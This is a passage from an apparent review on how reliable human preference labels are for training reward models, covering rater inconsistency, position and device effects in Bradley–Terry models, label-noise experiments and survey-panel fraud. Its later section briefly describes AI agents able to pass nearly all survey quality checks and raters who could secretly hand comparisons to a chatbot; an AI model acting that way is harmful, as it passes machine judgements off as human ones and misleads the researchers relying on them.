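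The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It covers only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to score the two prompts differently. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. In about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. Counting these cases as consistent lowers the rate of inconsistency from 35.7% to about 20%.

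The other three pairs are a better test, because the two prompts in each are much the same request in different words. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. It is hard to think of a settled view of harm that would justify a gap of 100 points, although people could reasonably see some difference between these prompts. Only one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

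The average score can stay nearly the same even when individual raters change their scores a lot. In a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, but 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, some up and some down. In the reactor pair, the change in wording lowered the group's average from 79.6 to 64.7.

### Does removing inconsistent raters change the result?

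Ghafouri and colleagues then examined whether removing inconsistent raters would change which prompts the majority considers harmful. For this they used a measure that doesn't involve repeated items. Three AI models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each theme in which a person had rated at least five prompts, the researchers calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme ÷ average variance of random sets of her scores

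Variance measures how spread out the scores are. Each random set contains as many scores as the theme. A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores for self-harm prompts, for example, vary about as much as her scores for unrelated prompts. Most raters had ratios below 1.

Raters with below-median ratios scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm than the others. The correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65, so raters whose scores varied more within themes tended to be more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and recorded whether most of them scored it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority classification for 18.6% of prompts.

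The effect looks smaller in Li and colleagues' appendix. The majority changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. If the simulation used all 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both comparisons. The effect would probably also be smaller in ordinary data, because they deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

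A more serious problem is that a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a rater is inconsistent. Li and colleagues used an AI model to write prompts at 11 levels of harm, so prompts on the same theme can differ considerably in harm. A rater who carefully distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones will have more spread-out scores than one who doesn't.

The limits of the scale may also contribute to the link with leniency. Suppose two raters put five self-harm prompts in the same order. The strict one gives 88, 91, 94, 97 and 100, and the lenient one gives 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100. Both give harmless questions scores near 0, so their scores vary widely across all themes. The strict rater will have a lower ratio because her self-harm scores have little room to vary near the top of the scale, even though neither rater has contradicted herself.

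Dividing by each person's usual variance only partly corrects for this problem, because the lack of room at the top of the scale affects harmful themes more than harmless ones. A very lenient rater would run out of room at the bottom in the same way, but the upper limit probably matters more, because the average scores for the clearly harmful prompts in the seven pairs were between 63 and 86. *Response Style Characterization for Repeated Measures Using the Visual Analogue Scale* (2024) also found that people use sliders of this kind differently, which can distort comparisons between them.

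It is unclear how much of the correlation these effects explain. Researchers could find out by checking whether people with high ratios also change their answers when they see the same prompt again. Until someone does this, filtering by the ratio risks removing people for being lenient. Some of that leniency may be a real difference of opinion. For instance, Li and colleagues found that people with less experience of online toxicity tended to give lower harm ratings.

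Ghafouri and colleagues did not show that filtering improves a reward model, and they describe this as an open question.

### Objections and replies

Developers might account for unstable answers by extending the Bradley–Terry model, for example with a term for how erratic each rater is. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge such extensions but argue that having no opinion should be treated differently from having one that depends on the wording. They add that inconsistency tends towards lower harm ratings, which a standard noise model would not predict. This second argument is weaker because it relies on the inconsistency ratio.

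Ghafouri and colleagues argue that systematic errors don't average out, even when developers collect many labels. The fall in average scores for the reworded reactor prompt supports this argument, but a single pair can't show how often this happens.

Careless reading could also explain much of the inconsistency. The researchers disagree because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, and inconsistency varied with the content and wording. But someone can pass an attention check without reading every response carefully. Carelessness could also vary with content, since people have little reason to concentrate on a greeting.

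Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that repeated items cost too much by saying that even a small number would be useful. They accept that human preferences may become less important as developers find other training signals, but point out that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still depend on them. They also concede that nobody knows how common these problems are or how much they affect trained models. In an abstract on the conference website, they only ask whether RLHF treats noise as preference, but in the paper's own abstract they say that much current practice does.

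### Repeating a comparison three days later

A rater can score everything 20 points lower on Tuesday than on Monday and still prefer the same responses. For training on comparisons, it matters whether she would choose the same response again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this directly. People supplied prompts from their own ChatGPT histories and saw two responses side by side, one of which drew on personal information about them. They answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

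Ten people returned after three days and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The share was 73.9% when their original answer was "much better" and 58.6% when it was "slightly better". The other 24 comparisons included answers of "about the same" as well as reversals.

A repeat rate of 68% is compatible with a fairly clear preference. Leaving ties aside, someone who favours one response in 80% of comparisons will make the same choice twice 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). The Bradley–Terry model treats preferences as probabilities, so changes in a rater's choice are not a problem in themselves, but they become one if they depend on the interface's layout or wording instead of the responses.

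The researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" labels because the weaker preferences seemed unreliable. The evidence for this difference in reliability is thin. There were so few comparisons that a gap of 15 percentage points could easily arise by chance even if they were all independent, and they came from only ten people. The researchers also selected pairs with large differences between the responses, so people might be less consistent on more similar pairs.

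People seem to be more consistent when a task has clearer criteria. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person labelled news articles by topic twice, and the two sets of labels agreed at about 0.80, where 0 is again chance. If chance agreement were 50%, 68% agreement would be 0.36 on a similar scale. GPT-4o scored 0.93 on the news task, but a model can be consistent by making the same mistake every time.

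None of these studies compared how consistent raters are on phones and on computers, and neither did the survey experiments on devices. Phones could plausibly make raters less consistent when they use sliders, which phone users have trouble with. On a slider 5 cm wide, 15 points is only 7.5 mm, less than the width of most fingertips. A slip of the finger could therefore make a rater look inconsistent by Ghafouri and colleagues' standard even if her opinion hadn't changed.

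## What does a reward model learn from labels that depend on the screen?

Some effects of the screen average out over thousands of labels, but others remain however many labels a developer collects. A small extension of the Bradley–Terry model is enough to tell them apart. The numbers in the four worked cases below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

### Adding the screen to the formula

In the standard formula, a rater's choice depends only on the gap between the two scores. The extended version is

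P(the rater chooses the left response) = σ(βΔ + γ)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Δ is the left response's score minus the right one's. β is the rater's sensitivity to quality on the device she is using. At β = 0 her choice does not depend on quality, and as β rises she picks the better response more reliably. γ is her bias towards the left side, so a positive γ means she favours the response shown there regardless of its quality. When β = 1 and γ = 0, the formula reduces to the standard one. On a phone that stacks the responses, "left" becomes "top", and γ may be different.

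The term for position comes from sport. Davidson and Beaver's 1977 model, described in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, multiplies the home team's strength by a constant. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) explains that this multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale, which gives the γ above. Using one γ for every pair is a simplification. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) allows order to matter more between strong chess players than between weak ones. Position might likewise matter more between two excellent responses, where raters can find little else to separate them.

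We can see what a reward model would learn by calculating the share of raters who choose the better response and then finding the fitted gap, which is the score gap that would produce this share under the standard formula.

### Case 1: a pull towards the left

Suppose one response is better by 1 point, and β and γ are both 1. When the better response is on the left, raters choose it with probability σ(1 + 1), or 88%. When it is on the right, Δ is −1 and the bias toward the left exactly offsets the difference in quality, so raters choose the left response with probability σ(−1 + 1), or 50%.

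| Where the better response appears (illustrative numbers) | Raters who choose it | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Either side, if there were no pull | 73% | 1.00 |
| Left or right at random | 69% | 0.80 |
| Always on the left | 88% | 2.00 |
| Always on the right | 50% | 0.00 |

Random placement stops position from favouring either response, so two equally good responses would each be chosen 50% of the time. But when one response is better, the labels still don't show the true size of the difference. Fixed placement is worse, because the reward model learns the effect of position as if it were quality. If raters favoured the left and a form always showed a new model's responses there, anything typical of that model's writing would earn a higher score.

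*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a general rule for the shrinkage in a study of AI judges, which are language models that compare other models' responses. When two responses are close in quality, random placement multiplies the gap by about 1 − D², where D is the share of choices going to the first position minus the share going to the second when the responses are equally good. In the illustration, D is 0.46, so the rule gives 0.79, close to the fitted 0.80. If a judge picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and only 36% of the gap remains. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the answers doesn't prevent the shrinkage, because the average is the same as under random placement.

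Shrinkage does little harm if it affects all pairs about equally. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because developers use it to find good responses, not to predict votes. The size of the gaps between scores does matter when training penalises straying from the earlier system, but only relative to the strength of the penalty, τ. Shrinking every gap to 80% of its size has the same effect as making τ 25% larger, so a developer can compensate by lowering τ.

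A developer who knows where each response appeared on the screen can also estimate γ and recover the true gap. This is usually impossible because labels are recorded without the positions.

### Case 2: less careful answers on phones

Now suppose position has no effect, but raters are half as sensitive on phones, with a β of 0.5 instead of 1. If one response is better by 1 point, 73% of computer raters and 62% of phone raters choose it. With equal numbers of each, raters choose it in 68% of comparisons, and the fitted gap is 0.74 points.

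The reward model still ranks the responses in the right order. As long as β is above zero, each group prefers the better response more often than not, so any mixture of the groups does too. Random slips of the finger can also weaken a preference without reversing it. If a fifth of all labels flipped at random, a 73% preference would fall to 64%.

This reassurance depends on phones and computers having similar shares of each kind of comparison. Sun and colleagues note that reward-model data typically includes each response in only one comparison, so the model has to rank most responses indirectly. Suppose response A is 1.5 points better than response C, and only phone raters compared those two. Response B is 1 point better than C, and only computer raters compared them. If phone raters are half as sensitive as computer raters, their labels make A's lead over C look like 0.75 points. The reward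 model would then rank B above A, although A is better by half a point. This could happen if a company sent short, casual tasks to phones and long ones to computers.

### Case 3: a long response on a small screen

Here the device changes what raters think of a particular kind of response. Suppose a longer response is better by 0.5 points, but reading it on a phone is tiresome enough to cost it 1 point. The cost belongs to the response and not to its position, so it is an extra term in the formula:

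- On a computer, the longer response wins with a chance of σ(0.5), or 62%.
- On a phone, it wins with a chance of σ(0.5 − 1.0), or 38%.

If 70% of the labels come from phones, the longer response wins only 45% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it 0.20 lower than the shorter one. Collecting a million labels instead of a thousand only makes the 45% estimate more precise. Randomizing which side each response appears on doesn't help either, because a response is equally long on both sides.

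Whether this counts as an error depends on who will read the AI system's answers. If the users also read on phones, scrolling is inconvenient for them, and a reward model that favours short responses may serve them well, though it would serve computer users badly. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the general problem as deciding what to estimate, such as an average preference, a subgroup's preference or an individual's.

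A much smaller effect could matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* examines a similar mechanism in which distress, not the device, shifts raters' judgements, and its numbers are also illustrative. If 20% of labels come from affected raters, and these raters are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response, the overall share of choices going to that kind rises by 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53% gives a fitted gap of 0.12. The last stage of training multiplies the odds of producing such a response by e^(0.12/τ), which is 3.3 if we take a τ of 0.1 as an example.

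The shift remains even if every rater works independently. Shared working conditions also make raters' errors similar, so each additional label gives the developer less information. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Raters who all use the same phone app might have similarly correlated errors, but nobody has measured this correlation for preference labels.

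### Case 4: a readier thumbs up on phones

A thumbs vote rates a single response, so the chance of approval depends on that response's score and on how readily the person approves. Suppose two responses are equally good, each with a score of 0, and acquiescence adds 0.5 for phone users. Computer users then approve of either response 50% of the time, and phone users 62% of the time. If the first response gets 80% of its votes from phones and the second gets 20%, their approval rates are 60% and 52%. A model fitted to these votes would score the first response 0.30 points higher.

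If both kinds of response got the same share of their votes from phones, their approval rates would be equal and the bias would cancel. The bias becomes a problem when the device is linked to the kind of response. For example, if a product gave shorter answers on phones, the votes would make short answers look better than they are. A link between the device and the topic is less serious, because the last stage of training compares responses to the same prompt, and a bonus for the whole topic raises all their scores equally. Part of the bonus might still go to a style of writing that is common on that topic, though, if the reward model learns to score that style higher.

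Acquiescence has no direct counterpart in a forced choice. If a rater tends to add 0.5 to every score, she adds it to both responses, and the gap between them stays the same. A habit of clicking on the left is a position effect and belongs in γ. Acquiescence can still affect comparisons that a developer builds from separate scores, because a phone rater may have scored one response and a computer rater the other.

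### Extreme responding and the strength of a preference

Extreme responding can affect the reward model when developers use the strength of preferences in training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to do this, all of which change the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

One method treats each rating as a probability, so "significantly better" might count as a 95% chance of winning and "better" as 85%. These correspond to score gaps of 2.9 and 1.7, so a rater who always chooses "significantly better" when she thinks "better" widens the gap by 1.2 points. Another method, used for Meta's Llama 2, requires the preferred response to lead by a margin, such as 3 points for "significantly better" and 2 for "better".

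The method NVIDIA used counts strong preferences up to three times, which can overturn a majority. If two raters find A slightly better and an extreme responder finds B much better, A has a weight of 2 and B has 3, so the reward model learns to prefer B. With plain comparisons, A would win two to one. If all raters were equally extreme, the extra weight would apply to both sides and cancel out. Surveys have not established that phones make people's answers more extreme, so this is only a possible way for the device to affect the reward model.

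Afsharrad and colleagues propose estimating from the data how large a score gap each answer stands for, instead of setting it by hand. Their model learns a set of thresholds, and a rater's answer depends on which thresholds the score gap exceeds. To test it, they moved labels on a seven-point scale by one step. Even when they moved every label, the average score on RewardBench stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. The thresholds can adjust to a shift that affects everyone. It also helps that one step on this scale can turn a win into a tie but never into a win for the other response.

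A version with separate thresholds for each side could also absorb a constant pull to the left, because moving all the thresholds has the same effect as adding γ. In the tests, the version with mirrored thresholds usually did better, perhaps because the pull was weak in this data or the extra thresholds were hard to estimate. Neither version had separate thresholds for different groups of raters, which a developer would need if only phone raters gave extreme ratings.

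### What happens when researchers add random errors

In Case 2, random errors should weaken a reward model's preferences without reversing them. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested this in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* by randomly flipping labels in four public datasets and training reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance holds up until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. As they flipped more labels, the predicted chance that the better response would win moved towards 50%, as the formula implies.

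The paper's conclusion is a little generous. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but random guessing is right half the time. If the best accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would mean an accuracy of about 55%, barely better than guessing.

Wrong labels can also damage a reward model without lowering its accuracy much. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the test on a public Anthropic dataset with two models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap in score between preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive, falling by half when 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. These results roughly match the Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts halving at 25% for close pairs.

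Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels flipped, the chosen responses were no better than random ones, which is unsurprising because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. But the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the selection was working. Wu judged quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have thought of the responses.

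On a phone, mistaken taps could cause this kind of random error, and raters might not notice them. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared AI responses and then explained their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One praised the accuracy of a response that called Lucifer a planet. Asking for an explanation would therefore catch few mistaken taps.

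### What happens when errors follow a pattern

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels, chosen by the score gap between the two responses. Flipping the pairs with the widest gaps left most of the signal intact, but flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, preferences reversed on 23% of pairs in the first case and 40% in the second. This matters for screens because a modest position effect or extra reading effort can change the winner only when two responses are close. But Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, whereas a screen would change only some of them.

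Many tests of noisy labels leave out patterns of this kind. Sun and colleagues simulated raters with a β between 0.5 and 10, who chose the worse response in 5% to 38% of comparisons. Bradley–Terry reward models did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. With more errors, an ordinary classifier trained to predict from each response alone whether it had won or lost worked better. The simulated raters made more mistakes on close pairs but had no bias towards any kind of response, so the results apply to case 2 and not to case 3.

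The same limit applies to training methods designed to tolerate errors. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) covers losses that tolerate errors equally likely in either direction. One of its tests uses pairs of handwritten digits, where the higher digit tends to win and the researchers flip 10% to 40% of the labels at random. The phone raters' errors in case 3 are different because they all favour the shorter response. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) considers errors that depend on the content. It shows that wrong labels dominate training where the chance of error is high, so the reward model fits the errors instead of the true preference.

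*ABC-Align* (2026) describes a simulation that separates the two kinds of error. Each response has 20 features, and its true score is a weighted sum of them. Ordinary raters add random noise to the comparison. A biased source adds no noise but uses slightly wrong weights, and more of its labels are wrong the further those weights are from the true ones. A phone rater who dislikes length is like the biased source, even if her answers are consistent.

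Careful selection of data can make a consistent bias worse. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, note that most datasets contain one label per pair. Estimating the true share of votes for a close pair to within 10 percentage points would take up to 97 labels, which is far too expensive. They instead train a first reward model, drop the pairs whose two responses it scores similarly, and train again on the rest. This improved the results for three language models.

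But the first reward model was itself trained on labels affected by the screen. In the illustration from case 3, its scores differ by only 0.20 when the longer response is truly better by 0.5. When the shorter response is better by 0.5, the phone raters' dislike of length widens the gap to 1.15. The filter would drop the first kind of pair and keep the second, leaving a dataset in which short responses nearly always win. Lin and colleagues did not test their filter on labels with this kind of bias.

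Poor labels may also make a reward model's scores depend more on length. In Wu's results, the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 when half were flipped. The two figures may not be the same type of correlation, because the paper uses different symbols for them. If they are comparable, a reward model trained on poor labels may rely more on easily visible features, so careless phone raters could increase the effect of length even if they have no opinion about it.

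### Models with a term for each rater

Developers can estimate a separate β for each rater, so that labels from raters with a low β have less influence on the scores. Liu, Shi and Sun review several such models, including some in which β varies with the type of prompt or the rater's background. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) comes closest to what a developer would need for devices. It makes β depend on information about the context and estimates it together with the scores, updating each in turn. The device could be part of that information, though the paper presents β as a measure of expertise.

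A developer can estimate only the ratio between two sensitivities from labels, because doubling every score and halving every β leaves the predictions unchanged. The developer would therefore have to fix one β, for example by setting it to 1 on computers, and estimate the β for phones relative to it. In case 2 this would be enough to correct the problem, including the wrong ranking of A and B.

In case 1 the estimate of sensitivity could be misleading, because a pull to one side looks like carelessness in a model without γ. Liu, Liu and colleagues found this among 18 AI judges. A version of DeepSeek-R1 chose the first response in more than 99% of comparisons when it was shown the same pairs in both orders, and it ranked 17th for sensitivity in a model without a position term. Including position raised the estimate for 14 of the 15 judges that the researchers could compare. It almost doubled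 the estimate for Llama-4-Scout, from 0.36 to 0.67. Across the judges, the size of the change closely matched the 1 − D² rule.

Adding a position term also improved predictions of new judgements in four datasets, and in three of them it changed which judges a developer would discard as the least sensitive. In one dataset it moved GPT-4 into first place, above an early Claude model, in agreement with human votes. If phone raters tend to favour the top response, a developer who estimated only their β might similarly dismiss them as careless, even though a position term could recover useful judgements from their labels.

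A separate β does not solve case 3 either. Most raters there use phones, so the scores would follow their dislike of length, and the computer raters would seem unreliable because they disagree. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier models, which adjust β for the overall situation rather than for the particular responses a person is judging.

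Case 3 needs a term for the content. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) adds such terms to a Bradley–Terry model of votes on compar:IA, the French comparison website. It includes differences in how the responses look, such as length and formatting, as well as the identity of the two AI models. This shows how the ranking changes after allowing for presentation, but it assumes that length has the same effect on all voters. Some of the personalised reward models that Liu, Shi and Sun review instead let the weight of each feature of a response depend on information about the rater. If that information included the device, the model could learn a larger penalty for length on phones.

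Even then, the labels would show only that phone and computer raters differ by 1 point in their view of length, not which group is right. The developer would still have to decide whose reading experience the AI system should serve. And if phone raters compared only short responses, the model couldn't estimate how much length affects their judgements.

None of this work compares labels from phones with labels from computers. Most of the researchers flipped labels artificially, simulated raters, or studied AI judges, which don't use a screen. The compar:IA votes came from real people, but the model fitted to them has no term for the device. Public preference datasets usually leave out the device too, so outsiders can't add it to these models later. Kern and colleagues showed that real differences between screens can affect a trained model, but their models classified tweets and they did not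 compare devices. For preference labels, the values of β and γ on a phone are unknown, and so is the penalty for a long response. Until someone estimates them, no one can tell whether phones only weaken what a reward model learns (case 2) or reverse some of it (case 3).

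## How do raters differ from the members of survey panels?

Most people in the phone experiments belonged to survey panels. Applying the results to AI labels assumes raters would react to a small screen in much the same way. But companies recruit raters differently, pay them for different work and often have them repeat the same task thousands of times. Raters may also use different devices.

### Five sources of people

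American researchers usually build a probability panel from the Postal Service's list of nearly all home addresses. They pick addresses at random, invite people by mail and send surveys to those who join. They know the chance of picking each address but not the chance that someone there will agree to take part, according to Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*.

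Opt-in panels recruit members through advertisements or websites that offer rewards, or let people sign up directly. Some suppliers are marketplaces that combine members of several panels.

A crowdsourcing platform, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), is a website where employers hire people for small online jobs like transcribing a recording or labelling an image. Prolific, another platform, focuses on research, and Kern et al. and Broukhim et al. recruited their raters there. Workers sign themselves up, so they resemble opt-in panel members more than people whose addresses were selected at random.

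AI companies also contract raters for longer projects, directly or through a supplier. Finally, people who use an AI product may vote on its responses, for example with a thumbs up.

| Pool | Pay | Screening | Training | Repetition | Known composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability panel | Often a small incentive | Only people selected at random can join | None | Occasional surveys on changing topics | Detailed, and comparable with official figures |
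| Opt-in panel | Money or other rewards | Quotas for traits such as age; quality checks vary | None | Many surveys, often market research | Members' own reports |
| Crowdsourcing platform | A fee for each job | Sometimes a minimum approval rate for past work | Instructions for each job | Often thousands of jobs | Workers' own reports |
| Contracted raters | Set by contract | Often trial tasks | Instructions on what counts as a good response | The same task many times | Rarely public |
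| Users who vote in a product | Usually none | None | None | Whenever they feel like it | Rarely known outside the company |

These differences could make device effects either smaller or larger. A contracted rater who has studied the instructions is less likely than a panel member to miss an instruction on a badly formatted phone page. But after a thousand comparisons, the rater may have picked up habits that someone answering a single survey has no time to form, such as skimming everything below the first screen. We can't tell from the device experiments which matters more.

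### How well do survey samples match the public?

Researchers can test how closely a sample matches the public by asking about things that official records also cover, such as smoking or voting. In 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, with about 5,000 American adults in each. It compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from government surveys and records. If 47% of voters chose a candidate and the estimate from a sample was 42%, the error was 5 percentage points.

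After the researchers weighted all six samples in the same way, the average error was 2.6 points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. The gap was wider for some groups, including adults under 30 and Hispanic adults. On the 25 benchmarks available for subgroups, the average error in the opt-in samples was 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, compared with 3.6 for both groups in the probability panels.

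One of the probability panels was Pew's own, but the other two did about as well, so Pew probably did not simply favour its own panel. Random selection has weaknesses too. All three probability panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, because people interested in politics are more willing to join a panel. The opt-in samples were within 3 points.

These benchmarks are mostly facts about people's lives, and there is no official record of their opinions. But samples can differ greatly on opinions too. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* describes an opt-in poll in which 20% of respondents under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked a randomly selected sample, the figure was 3%. The two groups' real beliefs could hardly differ that much, so many of the opt-in answers were probably insincere.

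### People who approve of everything

Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, looked for bogus respondents among 62,639 people from six American sources. They counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, said they lived outside the United States, repeatedly wrote answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything.7% of respondents from a crowdsourcing platform met this definition, compared with 4% to 6% from three opt-in sources and 1% from each of two panels recruited by address.

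Of these people, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of the health care law passed under Barack Obama. Random answers would have added noise without favouring either side, but these answers leaned towards approval. Some people wrote "Great product" in answer to questions that weren't about products, apparently because they assumed every survey was market research and wanted to please whoever was paying.

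Approving of everything was one of the ways to count as bogus, so the definition partly guarantees this result. Kennedy and colleagues therefore looked at the bogus respondents who didn't meet that criterion. Among those who had taken the survey more than once, 80% approved of the health care law and 42% had a favourable view of Vladimir Putin, compared with about 50% and 9% in good polls at the time. The definition alone therefore doesn't explain the tendency to approve.

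In a follow-up experiment, the researchers shuffled the order of the options. People still sought out the positive ones, so they weren't just clicking the first one. This is better evidence of acquiescence than the extra "Strongly agree" answers in the Danish survey.

Removing bogus respondents had a small effect on ordinary results. It lowered the share who thought the country was heading in the right direction by 2 points in the opt-in samples and 4 points in the crowdsourced sample, but made no difference in the panels recruited by address. In all the samples, it made little difference to how people answered questions without an obviously positive answer, such as which party they support.

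Common quality checks caught few of the bogus respondents. On an attention check, 84% chose "Silver" as instructed, and 87% passed a check for suspiciously fast answers. Open questions worked better. When asked what leaders in Washington should get done, 117 people pasted in text from online biographies of George Washington.

Bogus respondents also distort the results for some groups much more than for others. Suppose 60 people in a sample of 1,000 are bogus, and half of them click "yes" when asked whether they belong to a certain minority. If 94 of the 940 sincere respondents really belong to it, 30 of its 124 apparent members (24%) are bogus, compared with 6% of the whole sample. Kennedy and colleagues found that 30% of bogus respondents identified as Hispanic, compared with 10% of everyone in their study.

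The 2021 comparison found the same pattern with different questions. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, as did 15% of those under 30 and 19% of those who identified as Hispanic. In the probability panels, the shares were between 1% and 2%. A developer who wanted to know what young or Hispanic raters prefer could therefore get far more bad labels than the pool's average suggests.

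Neither study had people judge AI responses, so the effect on preference labels is inferred. The effect should be strongest when paid raters approve or score single responses. If 7% of raters approved of everything, a response that 20% of sincere raters liked would get 26% approval, and one that 60% liked would get 63%. The second response would still lead, but by 37 points instead of 40. If raters chose between two responses instead, the insincere ones would mostly weaken the measured preference. People who vote inside a product usually are not paid, so they lack the main motive for rating insincerely.

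The 2020 figures also apply to buyers who did little checking of their own. Employers on crowdsourcing platforms can demand a high approval rate for past work, and a company that hires a rater for weeks can watch for odd patterns. Contracted raters may therefore behave better, but there are no comparable figures for them.

### Answers written by AI

When Kennedy and colleagues collected their data in 2019, people who wanted to avoid writing an answer had to copy one from a website, but now they can ask a chatbot. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a series of surveys with 250 people and found that the share of participants who gave AI-assisted answers ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on MTurk. Countermeasures such as asking people not to use AI reduced its use but didn't necessarily improve the answers.

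The sample was small, and it is hard to prove that a chatbot wrote a particular text. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) avoids the second problem by matching ChatGPT histories donated by 408 weekly users with the work they had submitted on Prolific. Few submissions involved AI help, and most of those came from a small number of workers, but the people who had ordered the work routinely approved the AI-assisted submissions. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because workers with something to hide are less likely to donate their histories and may use other chatbots.

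The share of survey responses containing text that a person probably didn't write seems to depend heavily on the supplier. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found such text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool.

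Researchers disagree about how serious a threat AI agents pose to online surveys. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that autonomous agents can now pass nearly all conventional quality checks. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) respond to similar warnings by distinguishing three cases: a person who asks a chatbot for help, an agent that completes a survey after somebody gives it a link, and an agent that runs its own account on a panel. The third kind would need a believable history and would have to evade checks on its device and behaviour over many surveys. They argue that nobody has shown this happening on a large scale.

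The letter's distinction is sensible, and the warnings do go further than the evidence about autonomous agents supports. But one of the letter's authors works for Prolific, another used to advise the company, and the journal they submitted the letter to rejected it.

Most of this research concerns written answers, whereas a preference label needs only a click. But reading two long responses carefully takes time, and a rater paid for each comparison could paste both into a chatbot and ask which is better. The developer would then receive the chatbot's preference instead of the human one it paid for, and could not tell this from the click, as it might from copied text.

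### Who labels for AI companies?

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance website Upwork and the data company Scale AI to label data for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company chose them. In one test, candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as violent or political passages, and the company measured how often they agreed with the researchers. Candidates also said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary demographic survey. About three-quarters of these were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

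For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic evaluated crowdworkers mainly on the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the AI, without checking whether they made the same choices as the researchers or each other. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be good at judging the AI's responses. Evaluating workers this way avoids selecting for agreement but still favours people who write fluently.

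D'Alonzo and colleagues reviewed the technical reports, system cards and product documents that OpenAI has published on aligning its models since 2017. They conclude that RLHF falls short of survey standards, partly because developers don't properly define the population whose preferences they are measuring. Developers also tell raters in advance what "good" means, and they filter out disagreements or collapse them into a single answer.

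That is why D'Alonzo and colleagues regard RLHF as both survey research and content moderation. A moderator applies a company's rules about what may appear, and an instruction to prefer one kind of response similarly affects what a model will produce. The rules become harder to examine once training has built them into the model. The researchers also argue that companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge whether a model reflects a range of values. Their evidence comes from what OpenAI has published, so it can't show whether the company's internal practices are better.

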